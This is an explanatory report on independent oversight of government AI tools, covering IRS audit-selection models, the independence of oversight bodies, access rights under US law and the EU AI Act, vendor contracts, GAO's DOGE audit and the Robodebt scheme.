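# Ongoing Independent Oversight of Government AI Tools

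## What is independent oversight of government AI, and who carries it out?

In independent oversight of government AI, organisations outside a public agency's chain of command examine the AI tools it uses. These organisations, called oversight bodies, have a mandate to examine what the agency does, and their staff who carry out the examinations are called reviewers. Agencies use AI for tasks such as choosing tax returns for audit, matching faces, screening benefit claims and analysing intelligence. Oversight is ongoing when it has no fixed end date and continues for as long as the agency uses the tool.

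The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a tool called the Line Anomaly Recommender to help pick corporate tax returns for audit. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how it works. The tool covers companies with total assets between $10 million and $250 million, and the IRS has used it since March 2021 to find returns for new examiners. The model estimates each line of a return from how the lines usually relate to one another, compares the estimate with what the company reported, and bases the risk score on the difference. In an invented example, if the rest of a return suggests a deduction of about $2 million and the company claims $5 million, the $3 million difference raises the score. Before any audit, human classifiers review the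 output without seeing the scores, and the returns they consider high-risk become available to examiners.

Several people inside the IRS have to check a tool like this. Under a policy adopted in February 2026 (IRS, 2026), a manager in the unit that uses the tool approves it and formally accepts the risk. For tools with serious consequences, an AI Assurance Team of experts from several business units first reviews whether the project has the required safeguards. Only the chief AI officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, can waive a safeguard. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also calls this kind of check "independent". Its April 2025 memorandum on agency AI, M-25-21, requires a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the tool.

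A reviewer inside the agency may well catch mistakes that the developers missed, but the agency can also suspend the review. The IRS ran central reviews in 2024, suspended them in March 2025 when federal guidance changed, and brought expert review back in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI at the IRS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. GAO and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) review the IRS from outside. TIGTA included its review of the audit-selection models in its annual audit plan, and GAO began its study at the request of two members of the House of Representatives.

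### Four tests of independence

Oversight bodies differ in how far outside the agency they are. TIGTA, which audits the IRS, is part of the Treasury, as is the IRS itself. To judge how independent a body is, it helps to ask who appoints the reviewers, who can remove them, who sets their budget, and who decides what they examine and publish. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) has a counterpart to each of these questions. The world's national audit offices, known as supreme audit institutions (SAIs), first endorsed this standard in 2007 through their international organisation, INTOSAI.

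| | GAO | TIGTA | IRS AI Assurance Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates for the top post | The president, with the Senate's consent, for the top post | IRS management |
| Who can remove? | Congress, for causes listed in law | The president, who must give Congress notice and reasons | IRS management |
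| Who sets the budget? | Congress | Congress, separately from the IRS's money | IRS management |
| Who picks topics and publishes? | GAO, which also takes requests and orders from Congress | The inspector general | IRS policy sets the topics; results go into an internal inventory |

The American oversight bodies differ most in how their leaders can be removed. An inspector general monitors one department and is legally protected from that department's direction, but this does little to stop a president from replacing them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) put the number of inspectors general fired by President Trump at nearly 20. On 29 June 2026, in a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court held that the president may fire the heads of most independent agencies without cause (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court expands Trump's power to fire officials at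 independent agencies*). The Court's reasoning bears on any oversight body in the executive branch that relied on similar protection from removal. GAO is in a different position because it works for Congress.

A government can weaken oversight more quietly by withholding money. Newhouse also reported that in 2025 the administration put a hold on funding for the council through which inspectors general coordinate. To keep the executive out of funding decisions, INTOSAI proposes that the legislature ensure the audit office has enough money, and that the office be able to appeal directly to the legislature if it does not. *What is SAI independence*, by IDI, INTOSAI's development body, adds that the office should be free to spend its budget as it sees fit once parliament has approved it.

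An audit office can accept a request for work and stay independent, as long as it could also have started the work without one. GAO studied the IRS in response to a request, but it produced *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI rules, on its own legal authority. The survey lists ten "oversight and advisory groups" for federal AI, all within the executive branch. One of them, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, advises the White House and has the head of the White House science office as a co-chair. Although GAO's label includes the word "oversight", these groups coordinate and advise, and are not oversight bodies in the sense defined above.

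Oversight reports are rarely published in full. TIGTA's public report on the audit-selection models has many redacted passages, but TIGTA put the report through its own disclosure review. If an audited agency could redact an auditor's report without the auditor's agreement, it would have considerable control over what was published.

No oversight body fully meets all four tests. INTOSAI acknowledges in its declaration that no audit office meets all its provisions. The tests are therefore more useful for finding where pressure on a body could come from than for classifying bodies as independent or not.

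### The kinds of oversight body

Supreme audit institutions, such as the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), check whether a tool is worth its cost, does what the agency promised and complies with the law. They normally audit how the government carries out policy, not the policy itself. GAO can therefore examine whether a model selects the right partnerships for tax audits, but it isn't GAO's role to decide how much tax partnerships should pay. GAO has written an AI Accountability Framework for this work.

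An inspector general examines similar questions within a single department and can also investigate individual wrongdoing. Because their scope is narrower, inspectors general become familiar with the department's systems. For example, TIGTA examined particular IRS models and how well they select returns, while GAO's study covered the agency's AI as a whole.

Data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, focus on the people whose data an agency uses. They check whether the agency has a legal ground for using personal information, whether it collects more than it needs, and whether a person can contest the outcome. Many can issue binding orders for an agency to stop or change something, while auditors can usually only make recommendations.

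Intelligence review bodies examine work that is hidden from the public, so their reviewers need security clearances, which are official permission, granted after vetting, to receive classified information up to a certain level. They mainly assess whether surveillance is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Netherlands has a standing review committee for this, and the US has a privacy board for counterterrorism programmes. Outside review is especially important in the US because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) exempts intelligence agencies from its mandatory AI safeguards, though it encourages them to adopt the same practices.

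Independent test offices measure performance. For example, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions, and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. The office passes the four tests only in part because it belongs to that department. Expert committees cost less but have less power. Their members, such as academics, lawyers and local residents, read a police force's or ministry's proposal, question the developers and give advice that the agency can generally ignore.

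Local police oversight boards include civilians chosen by voters, mayors or councils. The boards consider whether a police force follows local rules on tools such as facial recognition and number-plate readers, and whether the community accepts those tools. For example, Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners voted on the city's facial recognition policy in 2019.

These mandates overlap but still leave gaps. A face-matching tool could satisfy an auditor on cost and a data protection authority on legality even though nobody has measured how often it picks the wrong person.

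### Why approval at launch is not enough

Even if an agency tests a model well and an outside body agrees that it did, the model starts to change after it goes into service.

Some of the change comes from routine retraining. TIGTA describes a second IRS model, for individual returns, which sends an examiner the three issues most worth checking. It runs about six times for each tax year and learns from the returns that have arrived since the last run. The Line Anomaly Recommender always trains on the most recently filed tax year. A newer version therefore replaces the one reviewers saw within about a year of approval.

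Agencies retrain models partly to guard against drift, a change in a tool's accuracy after launch because the data, the users or the tool itself has changed. (TIGTA, following GAO, defines drift a little more narrowly, as a change in the relationship between the input data and the predictions.) New tax law is an obvious cause. If Congress creates a deduction, honest taxpayers begin to fill in their returns differently, and a model trained on the previous year's returns may flag them for it. IRS managers told TIGTA that they had reduced this risk for the Line Anomaly Recommender by tying the model to each tax year. That is sensible, but retraining also replaces the approved version with one that nobody outside the agency has reviewed.

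Staff also find new uses for a tool that works. GAO describes an IRS model built to help select returns for research audits, which two other business units now use to select returns for risk-based audits. Research audits measure how well taxpayers in general comply, while risk-based audits target the returns most likely to be wrong. Evidence that a model suits one purpose does not show that it suits the other, and the two kinds of audit may affect different taxpayers.

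According to GAO, about 80 per cent of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved some contracting. The IRS now wants its contracts to require vendors to give notice before adding AI features to a product already in use. OMB accepts that an agency may have no access to a product's code, model or data. The agency must then test the product by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back. An agency in that position may learn of a change only because the vendor mentions it.

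Re-examining a model after each of six runs a year would be too expensive, and most runs probably change little. OMB instead requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change in the tool or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This threshold is reasonable, but the agency decides which changes meet it, and an outside reviewer who hears only about those changes can't tell whether the agency judged correctly. Continuing oversight therefore has to include occasional checks of the other changes.

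Like a single approval, a single outside audit can become outdated. TIGTA began its work in September 2023 and published in May 2025. GAO's study ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and the IRS issued three successive AI policies in that time. But INTOSAI warns auditors against growing too close to the people they audit, and that risk is greater for a reviewer who follows one tool for years than for one who visits once.

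### What reviewers examine

Most reviews start from four kinds of record.

An AI use case inventory is an agency's list of the AI tools it uses or is developing, and what each is for. OMB requires most US agencies to update theirs at least once a year and post a public version. At the IRS, an entry must be clear enough for a layperson and must name the official who approved the tool. GAO (2026) published details of 57 IRS uses that could be made public, but the IRS withholds others as sensitive. A reviewer can learn from an inventory that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, but not whether it works.

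The inventory also records whether the agency considers the tool high-impact. US federal policy defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every such use individually. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use qualify, from medical diagnosis to the identification of criminal suspects. The IRS adds a sixteenth in its own list, choosing whom to audit. An official may still decide, with written reasons, that a particular tool falls outside the definition. People could disagree about the Line Anomaly Recommender, for example. One could argue that the model is not the principal basis for the choice, because human classifiers make it without seeing the scores, but they choose from what the model presents to them. OMB says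 only that having a human in the process does not rule out a high-impact finding.

Before launching a high-impact tool, the agency must write an impact assessment that records the tool's purpose, data, expected benefits, risks and safeguards. OMB also requires the assessment to include a cost analysis, a schedule for reassessment, the internal reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Reviewers can later use the assessment to establish what the agency knew or believed at launch, and to compare the tool's results with what the agency promised.

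A test report contains the results of trials, and a good one also includes the data and method behind them. The method matters because it determines what the results can show. The IRS tested the Line Anomaly Recommender on the results of past audits, which can show whether the model would have picked out returns that examiners found to be wrong, but not how it performs on returns that nobody examined. For the individual-return model, the IRS ran a controlled pilot against the manual process that the model was to replace. That comes closer to showing a reviewer whether the model is better than the manual process.

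Logs automatically record who used a system, when, on what data and with what result. They are the best evidence of what staff did with a tool, as opposed to what the impact assessment expected them to do, and a reviewer can use them to spot a new purpose or a sudden jump in the number of people flagged. But the logs may no longer exist by the time a reviewer needs them. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether an audit trail counts as one depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, and agencies may destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them.

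This report therefore begins with what an oversight body can demand to see and what happens when an agency refuses. It then covers how reviewers read the records critically, check the agency's tests, run their own, and monitor the tool once it is in use. All of this takes technical skill, and reviewing classified tools also requires clearances. The report ends with whether an agency has to act on what reviewers find and how far the evidence shows that oversight works.

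## What can an oversight body demand to see, and what happens when an agency refuses?

To check a tool that scores benefit claims, a reviewer might want the impact assessment, the training and test data, the source code, a way to run the tool, and any information the company that built it has not disclosed. American and European laws each cover part of this list, and they differ in what happens when an agency refuses. The consequences of refusal can matter more than how broad the legal right to see records is, because an agency that faces none has little reason to hand over an embarrassing record.

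The table compares four rights of access. Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check whether products in the EU comply with EU law. The EU's AI Act gives them the same job for AI systems. Fundamental-rights authorities are public bodies that enforce EU rights law, such as equality bodies, which deal with discrimination.

| | GAO | US inspectors general | EU market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | EU fundamental-rights authorities (Article 77) |
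|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Any agency record GAO needs for its duties | All records and other material available to the department | Full documentation, as far as the task requires | Documents kept under the AI Act, through the market surveillance authority |
| Training and test data | Not named; covered if the agency holds it as a record | Not named; covered if available to the department | Yes, expressly | Not named |
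| Source code | Same as for data | Same as for data | Yes, if necessary and if other checks have fallen short | Not named |
| Live systems | Not named | Not named | Inspections, samples and reverse engineering | May ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test |
| Vendors' material | Subpoena, but only where a law or agreement already gives GAO access | Subpoena | Directly from the vendor | Through the market surveillance authority |
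| After a refusal | Formal letter, report to the president and Congress, lawsuit | Department: report to its head and Congress. Vendor: court order | Penalties, or an order to withdraw the tool | Depends on the market surveillance authority, or on powers under other laws |

### What American reviewers can demand

GAO's statutory right to information is broad. Under section 716 of Title 31 of the US Code (govinfo, *Availability of information and inspection of records*), each agency must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information GAO requires about the agency's activities, and GAO may inspect the agency's records to get it. Congress wrote the core of this provision in 1921, so it unsurprisingly doesn't mention models or training data. A data set or code file that an agency holds is very plausibly a record. It is less clear whether the right to inspect a record includes the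 right to run a tool on cases GAO chooses.

The statute also sets out what GAO can do when an agency refuses. If the agency does not provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to the agency head, citing the legal authority and the reason for the request. The agency head has 20 days to reply and must describe the record withheld and explain why. GAO may then report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress. Twenty days after that report, it may ask a federal court in Washington to order the agency to produce the record, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. An agency that stays silent therefore has at least 40 days between the formal letter and a lawsuit.

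GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that a record belongs to certain categories exempt from public release, broadly internal deliberations and law enforcement files, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. They must sign this certification themselves and explain it in full. For AI tools, the law enforcement exemption could matter most, since a police or immigration agency might argue that releasing details of a model would help people evade it.

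GAO has seldom taken the procedure far. In 2001 it wanted records of an energy policy group that Vice President Dick Cheney chaired. According to GAO, Cheney's lawyers would not discuss a compromise and maintained that GAO lacked authority. The Comptroller General sent the formal letter in July and then reported the refusal, only the fifth such report in the 21 years since Congress had created the procedure. GAO sued, and in December 2002 a federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. Congress responded in 2017 by confirming in law that GAO may sue to obtain records. This strengthens GAO's position, but the 2002 ruling rested on constitutional limits on who may sue, and a statute can't remove those altogether.

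The Inspector General Act, which CustomsMobile's *Authority of Inspector General* reproduces, gives each inspector general timely access to all records and other materials available to the department that relate to the programmes under review. This access overrides other laws unless Congress has expressly mentioned the inspector general and limited the access. A department therefore can't use a general confidentiality law to withhold these records from its own inspector general.

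An inspector general can also request information from other federal, state and local agencies and issue subpoenas, according to the official statutory text on govinfo. The subpoenas can compel companies, but not federal agencies, to provide information. If the department refuses a request, the inspector general reports this to the department's head, who may be responsible for the refusal, and can raise it in regular reports to Congress. Unlike GAO, an inspector general has no statutory right to sue for access. In practice, access depends heavily on whether the department's head wants to avoid a dispute with Congress and whether the inspector general feels secure enough to risk causing one.

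### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act is much more specific about what reviewers can see. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows the rules as they have stood since July 2026. When market surveillance authorities need it for their work, providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. If appropriate, authorities can get this access remotely through a software interface.

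A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a public agency can be a provider. A tax office that builds its own model must provide the access itself, but if it buys a model sold under the vendor's name, the vendor must provide it.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show both that it needs the code to assess compliance and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Starting with data and documentation makes sense for machine learning, because a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data, and the code may reveal little about whom the model flags. But a provider that wants to delay can argue that the authority has not tried every test.

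Article 74 builds on the general EU regulation on market surveillance, which covers products from toys to lifts. The text on EUR-Lex (2024) gives authorities at least the power to inspect without notice, enter business premises, and buy samples under a false identity to reverse-engineer them. They can also order a company to correct a fault, ban or withdraw a product, and impose penalties. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure, and national law may require them to go to court before using some powers.

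These powers suit companies better than ministries. The AI Act extends them to public agencies that use AI, but the regulation that grants them refers to premises used for a "trade, business, craft or profession", and a benefits office does not clearly fit that description. The Act also lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined. Where a state exempts its own agencies, the main threat is an order to stop using the tool.

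The Digital Omnibus changed how fundamental-rights authorities get documents. Under the original Article 77, an equality body investigating a benefits tool could request the documentation required by the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new text on EUR-Lex, it must ask the market surveillance authority, which grants access and, where necessary, obtains the material from the provider or the agency "without undue delay", though the Act sets no deadline in days.

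The equality body now depends on another authority's staff and priorities, but its right to access is broader. The new wording covers information as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format, and no longer limits the right to high-risk systems. The preamble to the Omnibus says that bodies with a direct right to information under other laws keep it. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the tool has infringed someone's rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test and be closely involved in it. For an equality body without its own technical staff, such a test may be more useful than a direct right to documents it can't interpret.

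The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for many systems in which one company developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, though not for systems that police or border agencies provide themselves. The office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep data that an investigation may need. If the company ignores a binding request for information, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that lacks information about an underlying model can ask the office to obtain it, and must then receive what is relevant within 30 days. This helps when an agency has bought a product from a small firm that knows little about the model inside it.

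Most of this will matter only later. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and require providers to document them. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, an authority can have a right to see documentation that nobody is yet required to write. Tools intended for public authorities and already in service before the relevant date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

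### When a company holds the material

An agency cannot give an oversight body material that its contract with a vendor does not entitle it to. Suppose a city welfare office rents a fraud-scoring service, sending claimants' details to the company's servers and receiving a score for each. The office has a user manual, some invoices and a record of the scores, while the company has the training data, the test results and the code. Even if the office answered every question in good faith, a reviewer would learn very little about why one claimant scored higher than another.

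The American bodies differ most in their access to company records. GAO can subpoena these records only where a law or an agreement already gives it access, so it may be unable to compel a company to produce them if the agency's contract lacks an access clause. An inspector general can issue a subpoena without such a clause. In the EU, the AI Act requires vendors to provide records whatever the contract says, but only for the systems and dates it covers.

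Federal contracts often contain an audit clause. The standard one in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, gives GAO access to a contractor's records that are directly pertinent to transactions under the contract. It doesn't require the contractor to create records it wouldn't otherwise keep. Such a clause works well for checking whether the government paid the right price. But a vendor could reasonably argue that the training data for a product it sells to hundreds of customers isn't directly pertinent to one agency's purchase.

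A contract for an AI tool therefore needs more precise terms:

- The right of access should belong to named outside oversight bodies as well as to the agency, so that the agency can't waive it on their behalf.
- The contract should list the material: documentation, test results with the data behind them, logs, and either the training data or a detailed account of where it came from.
- Reviewers need an account or interface through which they can submit their own cases to the version the agency is using.
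- The vendor should keep superseded versions and their records for a fixed period, including after the contract ends. Otherwise nobody can investigate a decision made two versions ago.
- Subcontractors, including the developer of any underlying model, should accept the same terms.
- Refusal should have a price, such as withheld payment or termination.

An agency has the most leverage before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Adding these terms to an existing contract is harder, and a small agency buying a popular product may have to choose between the vendor's terms and no product. Agencies can get around this by buying together through a single framework contract that already includes these terms.

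Vendors most often object that their code and data are trade secrets. The objection has some substance, because a competitor could profit from the details of a model, and someone who knew exactly which entries on a tax return raise a score could avoid them. Each additional person with access makes a leak a little more likely.

But the argument counts against publication much more than against inspection. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency it came from would have to, and GAO staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for disclosing it. Nor does commercial secrecy appear among the categories that allow the president or the budget director to block a GAO lawsuit. In the EU, reviewers must protect trade secrets, including source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. (That last duty is awkward for continuing oversight,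 since a reviewer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's has to show why the old data is still necessary.)

If confidentiality duties don't satisfy the vendor, reviewers can inspect the material on site without taking a copy. The AI Act applies a version of this to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and cleared staff from the market surveillance authority can consult it immediately or obtain a copy. On-site inspection protects secrets well, but it can weaken the review. Reviewers working in a vendor's office on a vendor's computer may not be able to use their own software or repeat a long calculation, and the vendor can see what they are looking for. Because on-site inspection works better for reading code than for testing a model, a contract that offers nothing else concedes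 too much to the vendor.

### Open refusal: GAO's audit of DOGE

Six agencies withheld some or all of what GAO asked for in an audit it published in September 2026. The audit concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut costs. DOGE had placed teams inside agencies, and GAO wanted to know which computer systems they could enter and whether they followed the agencies' security rules. The audit covered data security rather than AI.

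The work took 18 months, from March 2025 to September 2026. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four of the agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, which held personal information and data on contracts, grants, staff and finances. The four were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). GAO could not establish the extent of this access, such as whether team members could view or change personal data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to requests for information on access.

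Only three agencies supplied anything on security controls, and the summary of GAO's *DOGE* describes gaps in what each provided. The consumer bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence for the rest. Education produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and did not answer repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC reported that one member had undergone a background check in 2017 but would not confirm that the person had passed it. None of the missing records seems hard to find.

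The agencies gave several reasons for refusing. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reported that NOAA's general counsel did not believe GAO had authority to conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee. The consumer bureau, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also called the requests an undue burden and told GAO that they showed a misunderstanding of how the executive branch manages staff. FedScoop names only NOAA as disputing GAO's authority, but DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) counts two agencies that did.

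NOAA's objection has only a weak basis in the statute. The law provides for GAO to evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and does not list requests from individual members. But the same list begins with evaluations the Comptroller General starts on GAO's own initiative. If GAO could have begun this audit unprompted, it is hard to see why a letter from a minority senator should take away its right to the records.

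GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" to do the work and obtain the information, and that the agencies' reasons did not diminish its right of access. It added that it had routinely obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies for earlier cybersecurity audits, kept it confidential, and often reached compromises over sensitive material. That history weakens the claim that the requests were unusual. It also suggests that the agencies had become less willing to cooperate, since the core of the law had been in place for decades.

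Nearly two months earlier, Newhouse (2026) had reported in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* that agencies withheld information in another GAO review. In that review, GAO could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

The refusals matter for AI because GAO would use the same right of access to review a model. A reviewer of the welfare office's fraud score would need to know who can alter the model, who can see claimants' data, and whether those people have been trained. GAO made similar requests about DOGE, and they were simple ones. AI reviews also need many records such as tests showing that a model misidentifies people, and an agency that won't produce a signed form is unlikely to volunteer those.

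The government also gave DOGE broader access than it gave GAO's auditors. The executive order that created DOGE told agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. GAO's statute covers information and records, and GAO had to request them item by item. Its auditors had to rely on what the agencies chose to tell them about DOGE's access to the systems.

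### Hidden withholding: Robodebt

When an agency refuses openly, the auditor can at least report that something is missing. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the departments instead gave the reviewer misleading answers.

Robodebt was an automated calculation that didn't use machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, often spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. For example, someone might have earned A$26,000 in six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing. The system treated the benefits as overpaid unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

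In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that this use of averaging did not fit the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 after a surge of complaints. The office received an explanation of the scheme's rules and a legal opinion, written that month, that accepted averaging as a last resort. Social Services did not volunteer the 2014 advice at first, and it told the investigators that the scheme had changed since its lawyers first considered it.

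In *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, published in April 2017, the Ombudsman criticised the department's letters, its website and the burden on people who had to find old records. But the Ombudsman said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time, and it did not decide whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials later cited the report to defend the scheme. In November 2019, more than two years after the report, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

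A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been unfair and illegal. It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, including about how the scheme in operation related to the one lawyers had warned against. Its recommendations included a legal duty for department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

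Even without the withheld advice, anyone who worked through an example like the one above could have seen that averaging might give the wrong result for people with irregular work. The Ombudsman could have questioned whether a debt can be "accurate" when it rests on an assumption about income that nobody had checked. Still, a plain statement from the government's own lawyers would have made it much harder to treat the problem as one of poor letters and a confusing website.

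### Asking and searching

Most of the rights in the table let a reviewer ask for a record by describing it, and the agency then finds it and hands it over. This works when the reviewer knows that the record exists and the agency is honest about it. GAO knew that a sixth Education team member should have signed the rules, so it could report that the form was missing. A reviewer who has never heard of a legal opinion can't report that it is missing, and even GAO's power to sue helps only with records it knows enough about to demand.

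Reviewers with a right to search look through the files or systems themselves and decide what is relevant. EU market surveillance authorities come close to this with unannounced inspections. In the Netherlands, reviewers of the intelligence services can look directly into the services' systems. Canada's intelligence reviewers have a right to see classified files, and the Pentagon's test office has a right to see test data, but reviewers with a right to files still depend on someone to find them all.

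Logs that cover the right period can give an auditor some of the benefits of a search, because a system records entries automatically, whether or not they will later be embarrassing. When GAO examined DOGE's presence at the National Labor Relations Board, it reviewed the sign-in records of the team members' accounts instead of relying on anyone's word, and found no sign-ins to the relevant systems. But that finding covered only 16 April to 25 July 2025. The employee who made the original complaint alleged that the team arrived and gained access in March, so the logs that GAO described couldn't confirm or refute it.

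Searching exposes reviewers to a great deal of personal and secret information they don't need, and it takes far more time than reading a bundle the agency has prepared. An agency may also become more careful about what it writes down. Asking is probably enough for a routine review of a low-risk tool, but if a tool can cut off someone's income, reviewers should at least be able to search when they have reason to doubt an answer.

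A legal power to search is of little use if reviewers never exercise it. In 2017, Australian law already allowed the Ombudsman to compel documents and enter departments' premises, but the office relied largely on cooperation. Reviewers who prefer cooperation can still make concealment harder. Before choosing what to read, they can request a list of every legal opinion, test and version of a tool, including superseded ones. They can ask two departments the same question, or ask both the staff who run the tool and the managers who speak for it. They can also ask a senior official to sign a statement that the list is complete, which would make any omission a false statement by a named person.

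## What can reviewers learn from an agency's documents?

When an agency provides its records, reviewers normally read them before they test anything. Reading takes few resources and doesn't require access to a live system. Reviewers can learn that the agency skipped a safeguard, or that nobody can support a claim in the impact assessment.

In a documentation review, reviewers find out which tools exist, check how the agency classified each tool's risk, trace claims to evidence, confirm that the documents describe the version in use, interview the people who built the tool and those who use it, and record what is missing. This order is only a default, since an interview about one tool often turns up another that nobody listed.

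### What the file should contain

Reviewers need something to compare an agency's file with. GAO published its AI Accountability Framework for this purpose in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. The framework has four parts:

- Governance concerns whether the agency has set clear goals, assigned responsibility and planned how to manage risk, both in general and for the particular tool.
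- Data concerns whether the information used to build and run the tool is reliable and represents the people the tool will affect.
- Performance concerns whether the tool, and each component of it, produces results that fit the programme's purpose.
- Monitoring concerns whether the results stay reliable over time and whether the tool still suits the use the agency makes of it.

The framework divides these parts into 31 practices and gives questions and audit procedures for each. Agencies don't have to follow it, but GAO's auditors use it to support their criticisms. In its 2026 review of the IRS, GAO found one inventory entry that covered two tools, a translator that converts old computer code into a modern language and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. IRS officials argued that both served the same purpose. GAO cited the framework's advice to assess components separately if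 they have different functions, since one tool might be worth its risks even if the other isn't.

Vendors also have reason to read the framework, because they often hold the evidence auditors want. The law firm Nixon Peabody advised government contractors to heed the framework in *The Government Accountability Office's framework for AI use in the government* (2021).

Unlike the framework, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 binds agencies. It requires seven practices for high-impact AI, and agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had put them in place. The IRS policy of February 2026 repeats all seven. The right-hand column of the table lists the records an agency would ordinarily produce when carrying out these practices, though OMB does not require every record.

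| Required practice | Records a reviewer can expect |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test plan, test data, results, and a plan for reducing risks |
| Impact assessment | The assessment, with evidence for its claims about data quality and benefits |
| Monitoring after launch | Monitoring plan, regular results, and notes of any corrections |
| Training for staff who use the tool | Course material and records of who completed it |
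| Human oversight | Instructions on when staff must check or override an output |
| Remedies or appeals | Notices to affected people, the appeal procedure, and outcomes |
| Feedback from users and the public | Summaries of comments and the agency's response |

An agency can skip a practice if it obtains a waiver or, for a pilot project, a certification. Under the IRS policy, a waiver requires a written risk assessment specific to the tool, and the Treasury's chief AI officer must certify every year that the waiver is still necessary. So for each of the seven practices, the file should contain either evidence that the agency carried it out or a document excusing the agency from it. If the file contains neither, the reviewer can report a failure without evaluating the model.

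### Finding tools that nobody listed

Reviewers would naturally start with the agency's AI use case inventory. For its March 2026 review, GAO obtained the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025. It had 126 active entries, up from the 10 the IRS reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 65 were exempt from public reporting because the IRS considered them sensitive or because they were research projects, so the public could see fewer than half.

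GAO checked whether staff had completed the required fields and whether the dates were consistent. It found 62 entries with at least one fault. More than a quarter of all entries did not state an expected benefit, so a reviewer has nothing to compare those tools' results with. Nearly 10 per cent did not give the tool's status or stage of development. After losing staff, the team that managed the inventory had knowingly accepted partial entries because it preferred them to none. That was defensible, since reviewers may never learn about a tool that has no entry.

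Reviewers can't find tools missing from the inventory by checking the inventory alone. GAO found some by reading other documents and interviewing officials. ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI in its service, including for biometric identification, but the responsible IRS officials said they hadn't known this. The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit also used several contracted AI tools to gather online information for criminal cases, none of which were in the inventory. Officials there said that OMB's earlier rules on commercial tools were unclear, and that they might have left tools out to avoid exposing information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven entries.

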